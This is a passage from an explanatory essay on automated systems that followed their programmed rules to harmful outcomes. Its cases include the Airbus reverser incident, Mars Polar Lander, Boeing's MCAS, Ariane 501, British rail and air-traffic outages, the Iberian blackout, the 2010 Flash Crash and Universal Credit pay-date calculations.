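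Investigators spent a long time looking for a broken part. They tested the hydraulic valves, locks and actuators, and found that each actuator could pull its door shut within two seconds under that day's loads. Neither engine computer had logged a fault. When the manufacturer tested the software on a bench and moved the lever forward during an air signal, the computer followed its rules and did not latch the command.

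The two computers had the same rules but probably did different things because their inputs arrived at slightly different times. The ground signal and the lever position reach each computer through separate chains of other computers, each with its own small delay. The left engine's computer probably received "in the air" when it registered the lever moving, while the right one received "on the ground", though the reverse could just as easily have happened. The Danish Accident Investigation Board could not confirm this directly, because the recorder sampled the lever once a second and the ground signal four times a second, and stored the ground signal from only one side. The Board accepted the software logic as the only likely explanation.

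### A test that nobody had bounced

Regulators already knew that trying to take off again after selecting reverse thrust could be dangerous. In 1978 a Boeing 737 crew at Cranbrook in Canada selected reverse thrust, saw a snow sweeper on the runway and tried to take off again. The aircraft left the ground before one reverser had finished closing, and it crashed. Canada then required new designs to cope with a crew touching down, selecting reverse thrust, and then deciding to go around and taking off. Airbus considered the same scenario when it designed the A320, although European rules did not require this at the time.

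The A320's software passes that test if the wheels stay firmly on the runway. None of the certification rules mentioned a bounce, and Airbus had no record of the computer previously failing to command a reverser closed in this way. By April 2022, A320-family aircraft with this engine type had made over 95 million flights in more than thirty years.

The case meets two of the three conditions for a literal-instruction failure. The program followed its rules, and Airbus clearly wanted the reversers to close during an aborted landing, since it had examined that scenario before the aircraft entered service. The case does not meet the third condition, harm, which the crew avoided by a few feet.

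Airbus can also point out that the pilots were not using the system as intended. Its procedures require pilots to stop the aircraft once they have selected reverse thrust. Both pilots knew this rule, but the captain apparently believed he had decided to go around before the wheels touched. Both were also convinced that full forward thrust would close the reversers. The rule is a reasonable safeguard against pilots choosing to go around after selecting reverse thrust, but it is less effective when they are mistaken about what has already happened.

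Crews have continued to make the mistake of going around after selecting reverse thrust. *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop*, an Airbus article for pilots, reports about one such go-around a month. At Corfu in June 2024, an A320 commander applied full power before realising that the co-pilot had already selected reverse, according to Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB.

Airbus began work on new engine software, which it expected to be ready in 2025. The Danish board recommended that the European regulator, EASA, make the software compulsory on every engine of the main type affected, and that certification include a bounced landing. These recommendations don't bind EASA, and it is unclear whether the regulator has since ordered the software change.

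### Mars Polar Lander, December 1999

A landing program can also fail by registering touchdown too early. NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as the spacecraft was about to enter the Martian atmosphere, and never regained it. A review board at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported the following March that the most probable cause was a touchdown signal left over from earlier in the descent.

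The lander had three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that gave a signal when the foot met the surface. The engines had to stop within about 50 milliseconds of touchdown or they might tip the lander over, so the program couldn't wait for lengthy confirmation. It read each sensor 100 times a second and treated two consecutive contact readings from any one leg as a landing. The board traced what would then have happened:

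1. High above the surface, while the lander is still on its parachute, the legs spring out. The jolt makes at least one sensor give a brief contact signal.
2. The signal lasts for two readings, so the program sets that leg's touchdown indicator to true. No later step sets it back to false.
3. At 40 metres the program checks for faulty sensors by rejecting any that show contact at that moment. The jolt is long past and the sensor reads normally, so it passes.
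4. The program now has permission to stop the engines on touchdown. It finds the stored indicator set to true and stops them.

At 40 metres above the surface, the lander would have been descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so the lander would have fallen the remaining distance in a little over two seconds and hit the ground at the square root of 13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40, or roughly 22 metres per second. It was built to touch down at about 2.4 metres per second.

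Engineers knew that leg deployment could cause false sensor signals. The system requirements barred the program from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the surface, at a height first set at 12 metres and later raised to 40. They gave no reason for this and did not mention the jolt of leg deployment. The more detailed software requirements covered the sensor readings and when to enable engine shutdown, but did not require the program to discard earlier readings.

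This makes the case harder to classify than Warsaw. The program met its software requirements but broke a written instruction in the system requirements, because it used data from before the craft reached the permitted height. A strict reader could call that a coding error. It seems closer to a literal-instruction failure, since the purpose of the instruction did not reach the programmers, and a programmer who had never heard of the jolt had little reason to clear the indicator.

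The team ran a leg deployment test on the ground that could have caught the problem, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, so the false signal didn't show up. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

The board had no recording of the descent because the lander was designed without a transmitter link for that phase. Its evidence came from the code, leg tests and the similar lander that NASA was preparing for 2001. This evidence makes it very likely that the program would have stopped the engines at 40 metres if the lander reached that height in working order, but it doesn't show that the lander got that far. The board listed other possible causes, including a failed heat shield, loss of control during the descent and a landing on ground too rough for the legs.

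The repair needed only a small program change to clear the stored indicators before enabling the shutdown. NASA cancelled the 2001 landing but later refitted the spacecraft built for it as Phoenix, which landed safely on Mars in 2008.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Mars lander's program kept a true signal so long that it became false, whereas the signal on the Boeing 737 MAX was false from the start.

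The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a small vane on the side of the nose measures it.

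When the conditions held, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control columns. Five seconds after they let go, MCAS checked its conditions again, and if the angle of attack still read too high, it pushed the nose down again. The rule did not limit the number of repeats. Boeing originally planned for MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development.

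The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, one on each side. MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack vane that read about 21 degrees too high. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. Nobody had told the crew that MCAS existed. They extended the flaps again, and it stopped because it operated only with the flaps retracted. When they retracted the flaps, it resumed. MCAS activated more than twenty times, and the captain countered it for several minutes. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

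The second accident was on 10 March 2019. Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left vane failed and read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report gives the stabiliser's position in trim units, where a lower number means more nose-down. At 05:40:00 MCAS ran for nine seconds and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1. The pilots trimmed it back to 2.4. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS ran again and moved it to 0.4.

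By then the crew knew about MCAS from a bulletin that Boeing had issued after the first accident. They followed its advice and switched off electric power to the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS but also disabled their own trim switches. They still had a hand wheel, but could not turn it far enough because the air pressed so hard on the tail at that speed. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs from the pilots at 05:43:11, so the power had evidently come back on. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS ran for the last time, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

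### Did the automation fail?

After the two accidents, many people in the industry said that the automation had not failed. This is correct in the sense that MCAS responded as its designers had specified to a high angle-of-attack reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off. On this view, a vane failed first and then the pilots' response did. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that a crew would recognise unwanted nose-down trim and deal with it within seconds.

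Safety researchers who study automation reply that this draws the boundary of the system in the wrong place. Nobody installs a controller without a sensor, so the system Boeing put into service included the code, the vane, the warnings and the means of switching it off. That whole system could not detect that its information about the flight was wrong. Treating the vane as an outside problem makes the automation look more reliable than it is and gives designers less reason to help the crew take over.

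What people repair depends on what they count as part of MCAS. If they count only the code, the remedies are better vanes and better-trained pilots, but if they include the sensor, the remedy is to compare the two vanes the aircraft already had. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane, but colleagues dismissed the concern. The alert meant to warn pilots when the vanes' readings differed did not work on about 80 per cent of the MAX fleet.

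The wider boundary has its own difficulty, which is where to stop. The workshop that supplied Lion Air's badly calibrated vane and the mechanics who fitted it also contributed to that accident. If "the automation" includes everything that contributed, saying that it failed doesn't identify what to fix. A sensible limit might be to include only what the designers chose. That would include Boeing's decision to let readings from one vane move the tail repeatedly, but not the calibration error.

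Boeing's revised version of MCAS, which the US regulator approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once for each high reading instead of repeating, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

### How often does it happen?

These investigations show precisely how a rule led to an outcome. For Warsaw, investigators could identify the second at which each condition became true, and for Copenhagen, they could reproduce the computer's behaviour in a bench test. Even without a recording from the Mars lander, engineers could trace the stored signal through the code. Few of the hospital and expert-system cases can be reconstructed in similar detail.

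Accident investigations are poor evidence of how common such failures are, because a serious investigation normally begins only after something has gone badly wrong. The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty vane. They switched off power to the stabiliser and landed safely, and the aircraft was back in service the next morning. In 2019, the Copenhagen captain had also aborted a landing after selecting reverse thrust. Both reversers closed, though one door later came slightly unlatched, and no authority investigated because the event was not severe enough. Its cause seems to have been different, but a case with the same cause and an equally mild ending could easily have gone uninvestigated.

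Copenhagen is the only one of the four cases with even a rough rate. Airbus searched data from 3.4 million flights and found that about one landing per million flights was aborted after the crew selected reverse thrust. At that rate, the 95 million flights by aircraft with the affected engine family would have included about 95 such landings, and the closing logic is known to have failed in one. But the rate is based on only three or four events, so the true figure could easily be twice as high or half as high. The rate also doesn't show how many of those landings included a bounce at the wrong moment.

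There is also no count of the accidents that such rules prevented. The rule that kept the spoilers and reversers shut at Warsaw was meant to keep them shut in flight, and it may have prevented accidents on other aircraft. If a pilot pulls a reverser lever too early and the rule blocks it, there is no accident to investigate.

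## Inquiries into outages and market crashes

The braking rules at Warsaw kept the spoilers down on one aircraft, but a rule that runs on a whole fleet, or on a main computer and its backup, can stop every machine at once if they all receive the same troublesome input. Programs with different owners can also react to each other's output and push each other further from what their owners wanted. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from inquiries by regulators, network operators and the companies involved.

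### Stop when in doubt

Several of the programs in these inquiries followed a fail-safe rule, which puts a machine into a harmless state when it detects something wrong. A lift grips its guide rails if it starts to fall, and a railway signal turns red if its control circuit fails. Designers value such rules because they cover any fault the machine can detect, even one nobody predicted, whereas the homeowner with the sprinkler had to think of frost before she could guard against it.

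The designers have to be right that stopping is harmless. It usually is for a lift, but not for a pacemaker or for a rocket that stops measuring which way it is pointing.

Many designers add an identical backup that takes over when the main unit stops. If each unit has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down from wear on a given day, independently of the other, the chance of losing both that day is one in a million. But if the main unit stops because its program can't handle a particular input, a backup with the same program will stop on the same input. In this case, which engineers call a common-mode failure, the chance of losing both units is as high as the chance of losing one.

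### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996. About 37 seconds after its ignition sequence began, it swerved, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in software that no longer served any purpose.

Ariane 5 tracked its direction and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Part of the software aligned the instruments before launch and produced nothing meaningful after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had asked for this more than ten years earlier, for previous Ariane models, so that a launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes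 or more for a new alignment. A team used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project kept it, presumably because people saw no reason to change software that worked.

The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't be larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The conversion failed and raised an exception, the signal a program gives when it can't complete an operation.

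The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this, and the active unit did the same in the next 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit also sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the oncoming air and tore apart.

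Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed those three values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it.

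The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the failed conversion only part of the cause. It wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal", and it attributed that decision to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Shutting down a unit and switching to the other one makes sense if a component burns out. But on this flight neither unit had a hardware fault, and either could have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's direction. The Board recommended switching off the alignment software at lift-off and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best data.

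Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disputed the Board's emphasis on software and argued that the real faults lay in how the project had worked out the requirements for the whole rocket and its environment, and in how it had sized the onboard computing system. The two accounts differ over which engineers made the mistake, but in both the program did what they had told it to do, so the case is a clear literal-instruction failure. The evidence is unusually good because investigators recovered both units, read the stored details from memory and reproduced the failure in simulation.

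### Twenty-nine trains

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in Cambridgeshire, and Britain's grid lost at least 2,000 megawatts of generation. The grid operator had about 1,000 megawatts in reserve. Mains frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and it dropped from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. Automatic equipment then cut off over a million customers to stop the fall, as the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) explains. They all had power again within 45 minutes.

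The railway took much longer to recover, although its overhead lines stayed live almost everywhere. Two types of Siemens train, Class 700 and Class 717, were programmed to disconnect their motors if the supply frequency fell below 49 hertz. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) records that 29 of them shut down within a fifth of a second of the frequency falling below that limit. Most other trains kept running. The European standard for railway power allows frequencies down to 47 hertz, although a note in the standard allows trains to disconnect below 49.

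Siemens was partway through updating the trains' software. On trains with the older version, the driver could clear the shutdown by resetting the battery. The newer version imposed a permanent lock-out, which only a technician with a laptop could clear. Siemens had introduced the lock-out because a driver might otherwise reset the battery without knowing what had caused the shutdown, and restoring power to a damaged component could start a fire or electrocute someone.

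Low frequency in the power supply can make a train's equipment interfere with signalling circuits, but the danger lasts only while the frequency stays low. The frequency returned to 50 hertz in under five minutes, but the trains with the newer software stayed locked long after that.

Most conditions that trigger a permanent lock-out, such as a damaged part, occur on one train at a time, and one technician can deal with them. But a drop in frequency affects every train on the network. Eighteen technicians responded at first, and some had to get to trains in hard-to-reach places. Rail companies cancelled 371 services that day and cut short another 220.

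The regulator's report contains two conflicting sets of figures. According to the main text, 29 trains shut down, of which drivers restarted seven and 22 needed a technician. Two trains of another class were stuck behind them, for a total of 31 stranded trains, and staff evacuated 30. In the conclusion, the figures are 30 trains needing a technician and 23 evacuated. The main text is more believable, because 30 trains can't have needed a technician if only 29 shut down and drivers restarted some of those.

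#### What did Siemens intend?

The regulator concluded that the trains' collective response "was in accordance with the software design, but was not an explicit intention". Siemens told the regulator by email that the equipment was originally designed to stop when the frequency went out of range and restart by itself once it rose above 49.5 hertz. The company also accepted that a temporary drop should never have led to a permanent lock-out.

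Siemens's statement that it intended something else is fairly credible because it amounts to admitting a mistake, although a manufacturer whose trains have stranded passengers has an obvious reason to make it. The statement also doesn't contradict the regulator. Siemens had listed the conditions for the permanent lock-out, low frequency was among them, and the software followed the list. The engineers who wrote it probably thought about one faulty train and never pictured a whole fleet with nothing wrong.

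The email does not explain why neither version of the software behaved like the original design that Siemens described. Even the older version needed a driver to reset it. If that design was still a binding requirement in 2019, the trains violated it and the case looks more like a coding error. The regulator's account of how Siemens chose the conditions instead suggests a literal-instruction failure. Siemens agreed to remove the permanent lock-out for low frequency and to check whether the other conditions on the list belonged there.

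Automatic protection also disconnected small generators that afternoon. They are set to disconnect if the frequency changes too quickly, because that can mean they have been cut off from the rest of the grid. Between 350 and 430 megawatts of generation disconnected for this reason, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, and about 200 more disconnected unexpectedly when the frequency fell to 49 hertz. These losses worsened the grid's existing shortage of power. An oil refinery also shut itself down safely, but needed several weeks to resume full operations.

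### The flight plan with two DVLs

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday and one of the busiest days of the year for British aviation, the plan for a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly stopped the computer that processes flight plans for most of the UK. The backup stopped seconds later. The plan complied fully with international rules.

A flight plan describes a route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, converts each plan to a European format and adds waypoints along the route. It sends the airline's original plan and the longer list of waypoints in one message to NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace. A program at NATS then extracts the part of the route that crosses the UK.

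To do this, the program finds the points where the flight enters and leaves UK airspace on the longer list, then looks for the same points in the airline's original plan. Airlines don't have to include an exit point. If it is missing, the program takes the next waypoint on the longer list and looks for that instead. On 28 August the search went like this:

| Waypoint from the longer list | Position on the route | Result in the airline's plan |
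|---|---|---|
| APSOV | Entry to UK airspace | Found |
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | Missing, because Eurocontrol had added it |
| ETRAT | Next point after the exit | Missing for the same reason |
| DVL | Deauville, in France | Found, but this DVL was Devil's Lake, in North Dakota |

Devil's Lake and Deauville share a code, although they are about 4,000 nautical miles apart. The flight passed Devil's Lake hours before it reached Britain, so the program had a route that left UK airspace before entering it, and could not extract a UK section. It raised a critical exception, disconnected itself from the controllers' system so that no false data could reach them, and went into maintenance mode. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same search and also stopped. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

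The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reports that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another. NATS found that six conditions had to hold together for the failure to occur. The route had to contain a duplicated code, with one of the two places before the UK and the other after it, and the later place had to be close to the UK exit. The airline's own plan had to include the earlier place, omit the later one, and omit the exit point. The program had previously processed over 15 million plans, none with this combination.

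### Six hours to remove one message

The engineers on duty restarted the software at 08:59, 27 minutes after the failure, and it stopped again. They didn't know that another sensible rule was causing the repeated shutdowns. The messaging system that delivers flight plans keeps each message in a queue until the processor confirms that it has handled it. The processor never finished handling the French Bee plan, so it sent no confirmation, and the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the messaging system delivered the plan again and the processor shut down.

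The rule to keep messages prevents flight plans from being lost, and the rule to shut down prevents controllers from receiving false data. Together, these rules caused an outage that a restart could not end. The panel found that both systems were working as their designers intended.

A specialist engineer on call at home tried to fix the problem remotely, then drove in through heavy traffic and arrived at 11:47. His full restarts failed as well. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer's engineers knew how the two systems interacted, and 19 minutes later they told NATS to move the waiting messages into a separate queue. This removed the flight plan from the main queue, though they still didn't know what was wrong with it. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

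In the meantime, staff typed in flight plans by hand at about 60 an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 an hour that the program handles on a busy day. The controllers' system held four hours of earlier flight data, which went out of date as flights changed their times and routes. NATS and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions just after 18:00.

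Airlines cancelled the flights of about 300,000 people, and roughly 400,000 more had delays. The panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. Some travellers didn't get home until the end of the week, and some had packed their medicine in suitcases they could no longer reach. One disabled passenger waited two days in Portugal after her airline cancelled her flight home, and she had not fully recovered months later.

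### Should it have stopped?

NATS defended the shutdown because controllers rely on flight data to keep aircraft apart, and the program could not determine whether it had one bad plan or thousands. NATS also found no safety incidents caused by the failure, so the fail-safe rule worked if judged only by whether aircraft stayed apart.

The panel thought the program should have been designed to set the bad plan aside and carry on. Frequentis Comsoft objected that later messages often amend earlier ones, so removing one could corrupt later updates. The objection is valid, but the problem would affect one flight, which a person could have checked. To address NATS's worry about widespread corruption, the program could have set aside one unreadable plan and stopped only if several more followed.

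The backup is harder to defend. NATS and the manufacturer said that its main purpose was to cover hardware faults, for which identical software is fine. But when questioned by the panel, the manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the main system. A similar failure had occurred on Ariane 501 in 1996, where the main and backup units also ran identical software.

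NATS had also told the Civil Aviation Authority's panel that the program could not have passed the plan to a person, because the error stopped it from completing its checks. In June 2024, after the panel had finished its report, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software. That version detected that the result made no sense, sent the plan for manual handling and kept working. The manufacturer had rewritten much of the program in 2021, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known that the check ever existed. The panel reported this in an appendix and said that the finding strengthened the case for setting bad plans aside.

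Only part of this failure came from a program following its rules exactly. NATS had given the manufacturer a guide to how the search should work, which included a step for ignoring duplicate waypoints that came before UK airspace. The manufacturer's programmers missed that step. The program therefore chose the wrong DVL because of a coding error, although NATS admits that it did not turn every step in the guide into a formal requirement. The shutdown, the identical backup and the repeated delivery of the plan all worked as designed. Nothing would have gone wrong that morning without the coding error, but because of the rules about stopping, one unreadable plan caused a national outage.

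### The Iberian blackout

Shutdowns can also spread from one machine to another. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single cause. Voltage had been rising, and Spain had too few ways to lower it quickly.

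Many generators help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage. Protective equipment disconnects them if the voltage gets too high. When one disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and other generators reach their limits. Spain lost 355 megawatts of generation around Granada at 12:32:57, 727 around Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 across several provinces a second after that. Automatic equipment then cut off customers, as it had in Britain in 2019, but this is a remedy for a shortage of power and could not stop the voltage from rising.

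Not all of these generators were following sound instructions. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that a transformer at Granada disconnected on its overvoltage protection, and PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* describes rooftop solar units doing the same, so these machines followed their settings. Investigators could not establish why another 208 megawatts of small generators reduced output or disconnected, so it is unknown whether those followed their settings.

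A machine can also follow a setting that is itself wrong. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either departed from the official requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. If a generator met the requirements and still helped to bring down the grid, that was a literal-instruction failure, whereas an owner who set the limit lower than the requirements allow broke a written rule. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), has asked for a review of these settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections. It has an interest in the outcome of that review, since others blame its voltage control.

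### A book about flies for $23 million

Spain's generators interacted through the voltage on their shared grid. Two booksellers' programs did something similar through prices on Amazon.

In April 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at about $35, but two sellers offered new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. Eisen watched the prices for several days and saw a pattern. Once a day, the cheaper seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Later, the more expensive seller set its price at 1.270589 times the cheaper one's.

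If the more expensive copy costs *b* dollars, the cheaper seller changes its price to 0.9983*b*. The other seller then changes its price to 1.270589 × 0.9983*b*, or about 1.2684*b*. Each full round therefore raises both prices by almost 27 per cent, and after *n* rounds the more expensive copy costs *b* × 1.2684ⁿ. Ten rounds multiply the price by about 10.8, which matches the rise Eisen saw from $2.2 million on 8 April to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. A copy that started at $100 would have needed about 52 rounds to reach the 18 April price.

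Whether the prices rise or fall depends only on the product of the two multipliers. If it is below 1, the prices shrink towards zero. If it is exactly 1, they stay where they are, and if it is above 1, they grow without limit, because neither rule depends on what the book is worth. A markup of just 0.18 per cent makes the prices climb when the rival undercuts by 0.17 per cent.

Each rule makes sense on its own. Eisen guessed that the cheaper seller had a copy and wanted to price it just below the competition. The more expensive seller probably had no copy and planned to buy one from the rival if an order came in, so it charged enough to cover that cost. Both rules relied on the other seller's price reflecting a person's judgement about the book. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its program on its own.

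On 19 April the price of the cheaper copy dropped to $106.23, so somebody had evidently noticed. The other program, still following its rule, priced its copy at $134.97. As far as anyone knows, no customer paid millions for the book, so the case lacks serious harm. Eisen, an outsider, reconstructed it from public prices. His multipliers fit those prices very closely, but he was guessing at the sellers' reasons.

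### The Flash Crash

Interacting programs have done more damage in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. The American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint account of the crash that September.

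Their account centres on a mutual fund company that wanted to protect itself against a fall in share prices. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of this size, which the company made using both human traders and programs that took price and time into account, lasted more than five hours.

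The rule treats high trading volume as a sign that the market can absorb more sales without the price moving. But volume can also rise when nobody wants to hold what they have bought. The regulators found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program counted all that trading as volume and sold faster.

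The booksellers' arithmetic helps show when such a loop runs away. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands another *k* times within the minute. One sale then adds 1 + *k* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × (1 + *k*) more contracts in the next minute. If *k* is 3, the program sells 0.36 more contracts, and the effect dies out. If *k* is more than about 10, each sale leads to more than one further sale, and the loop runs away. This is a simplified model, and the true value of *k* on 6 May would have changed from second to second. The program could also have made the fall worse without *k* reaching that level.

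Two kinds of fail-safe rule then had opposite effects. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safety rule stopped all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause gave everyone time to think, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. In the market for individual shares, many firms' programs had rules to stop trading when prices moved too sharply, so that a person could look at what was happening. These firms stopped separately and withdrew their offers to buy and sell, so those still trading had almost nobody to trade with. Some of the remaining orders were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had ever expected to use, and shares in sound companies sold for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

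### Was the selling program to blame?

CME, which runs the futures exchange, rejected the regulators' emphasis on the program a day after the report came out. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running, and that the program had sold more than half of them while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and a large customer, but the regulators' figures support its last point, since they show that the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts when the exchange stopped trading.

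Some economists also emphasize other causes of the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that the market was already fragile when the program began, because trading had been growing more one-sided for hours, which made it risky for firms to keep offering to buy. Menkveld and Yueshen later pointed to the link between the futures and a fund that tracks the same index. Traders normally keep the two prices together by buying whichever is cheaper, but this stopped working around the time of the crash. The regulators had also described nervous traders and few buyers, so part of the dispute is about how much the program contributed.

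In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with using a program to push prices down by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Many economists doubt that his orders did much to cause the 2010 flash crash. If they did, that part of the crash was misuse, because he wanted to mislead other traders.

The selling program followed its rule, and its owner presumably didn't want to sell billions of dollars of contracts into a collapsing market. Whether the crash counts as a literal-instruction failure depends on how much of the fall the program caused, which can't be determined from the trading records. They show who sold what and when, but not what other traders would have done without the program. Nobody can rerun the trading of 6 May without the program to find out, whereas engineers could rerun Ariane's software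 with the same numbers and watch it fail.

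## Court rulings and public inquiries on automated benefit decisions

The purpose of a state benefit rule is usually documented, because governments publish the rules and explain their purpose to a legislature. When a claimant sues, judges decide what a rule means and whether the program applied it correctly. Sometimes they also decide whether a reasonable government could have kept the rule given its results. These questions resemble those in the test for a literal-instruction failure.

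Benefit programs in Britain, Michigan and Australia all went wrong in how they assigned people's pay to weeks or months. Each used a rule that worked well for people with steady pay on convenient dates.

### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, including many who have jobs. The Department for Work and Pensions works out each award monthly, over an assessment period that starts on the day of the month when the person first claimed. A program takes the claimant's pay from data that employers send to the tax authority, and calculates:

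award = maximum amount − 63% × (pay received in the period − work allowance)

The work allowance is the amount that some claimants, including parents, can earn before their benefit starts to fall. If the program receives no pay data for a period, it counts the claimant's earnings as zero.

Danielle Johnson, a single mother, worked as a dinner lady at a school that paid her £472 on the last working day of each month. She claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes how two paydays fell in one period in 2018. Her May pay arrived on 31 May. Because 30 June was a Saturday, her June pay arrived on Friday 29 June, the last day of the same period. The next period, from 30 June to 30 July, had no payday.

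Johnson's maximum award was about £950, and the judgment gives the work allowance for that year as £192. The formula then produces these awards:

| Paydays in the period | Pay counted | Deduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | £176.40 | £773.60 |
| Two | £944 | £473.76 | £476.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

These are close to her real awards, which were about £750, £480 and over £900. She would receive £1,547.20 in benefit over two ordinary months, but only £1,426.24 over one month with double pay and one with none. The difference of £120.96 is 63 per cent of one work allowance. She loses it because she has no earnings to set the allowance against in the month without pay and can't carry the allowance over.

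On the court's calendar for 2018, somebody with these dates has four empty periods and loses about £484 over the year. Johnson put the loss at £500. After the allowance rose to £292 in April 2020, losing four allowances cost a claimant about £736. The legal scholar Jed Meers gives a loss of £1,168 in *Fatally upsetting the computer*, but this is the total of the four allowances, of which the claimant loses 63 per cent in cash.

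The swings in payments from month to month also did harm. Claire Woods, another of the four claimants in the case, got £64.91 for a period with two paydays and £1,281.19 for one with none. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, used a food bank and told the court that she had twice attempted suicide. The government had designed Universal Credit to encourage people to work, yet Woods turned down a promotion because of the problem. She later took jobs at a livestock auction and a café, partly because their paydays were less likely to cause it.

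It is unclear how many people the rule affected. The judgment mentions "possibly 85,000 claimants", but adds that the two sides' statistics led to no very definite conclusion. The department's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) put the figure at under 1 per cent of working people receiving the benefit. The department expected about 3.25 million working households to be eligible once it had fully introduced Universal Credit, and 1 per cent of those is only 32,500.

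### A correct program and an irrational refusal

A lower court ruled in 2019 that the department had misread its own regulation. Earnings were to be "based on" the amounts received in a period, and the judges thought this wording left room to adjust for a payday that had moved. If their ruling had stood, the program would have been breaking a written rule, and the case would look more like a coding error.

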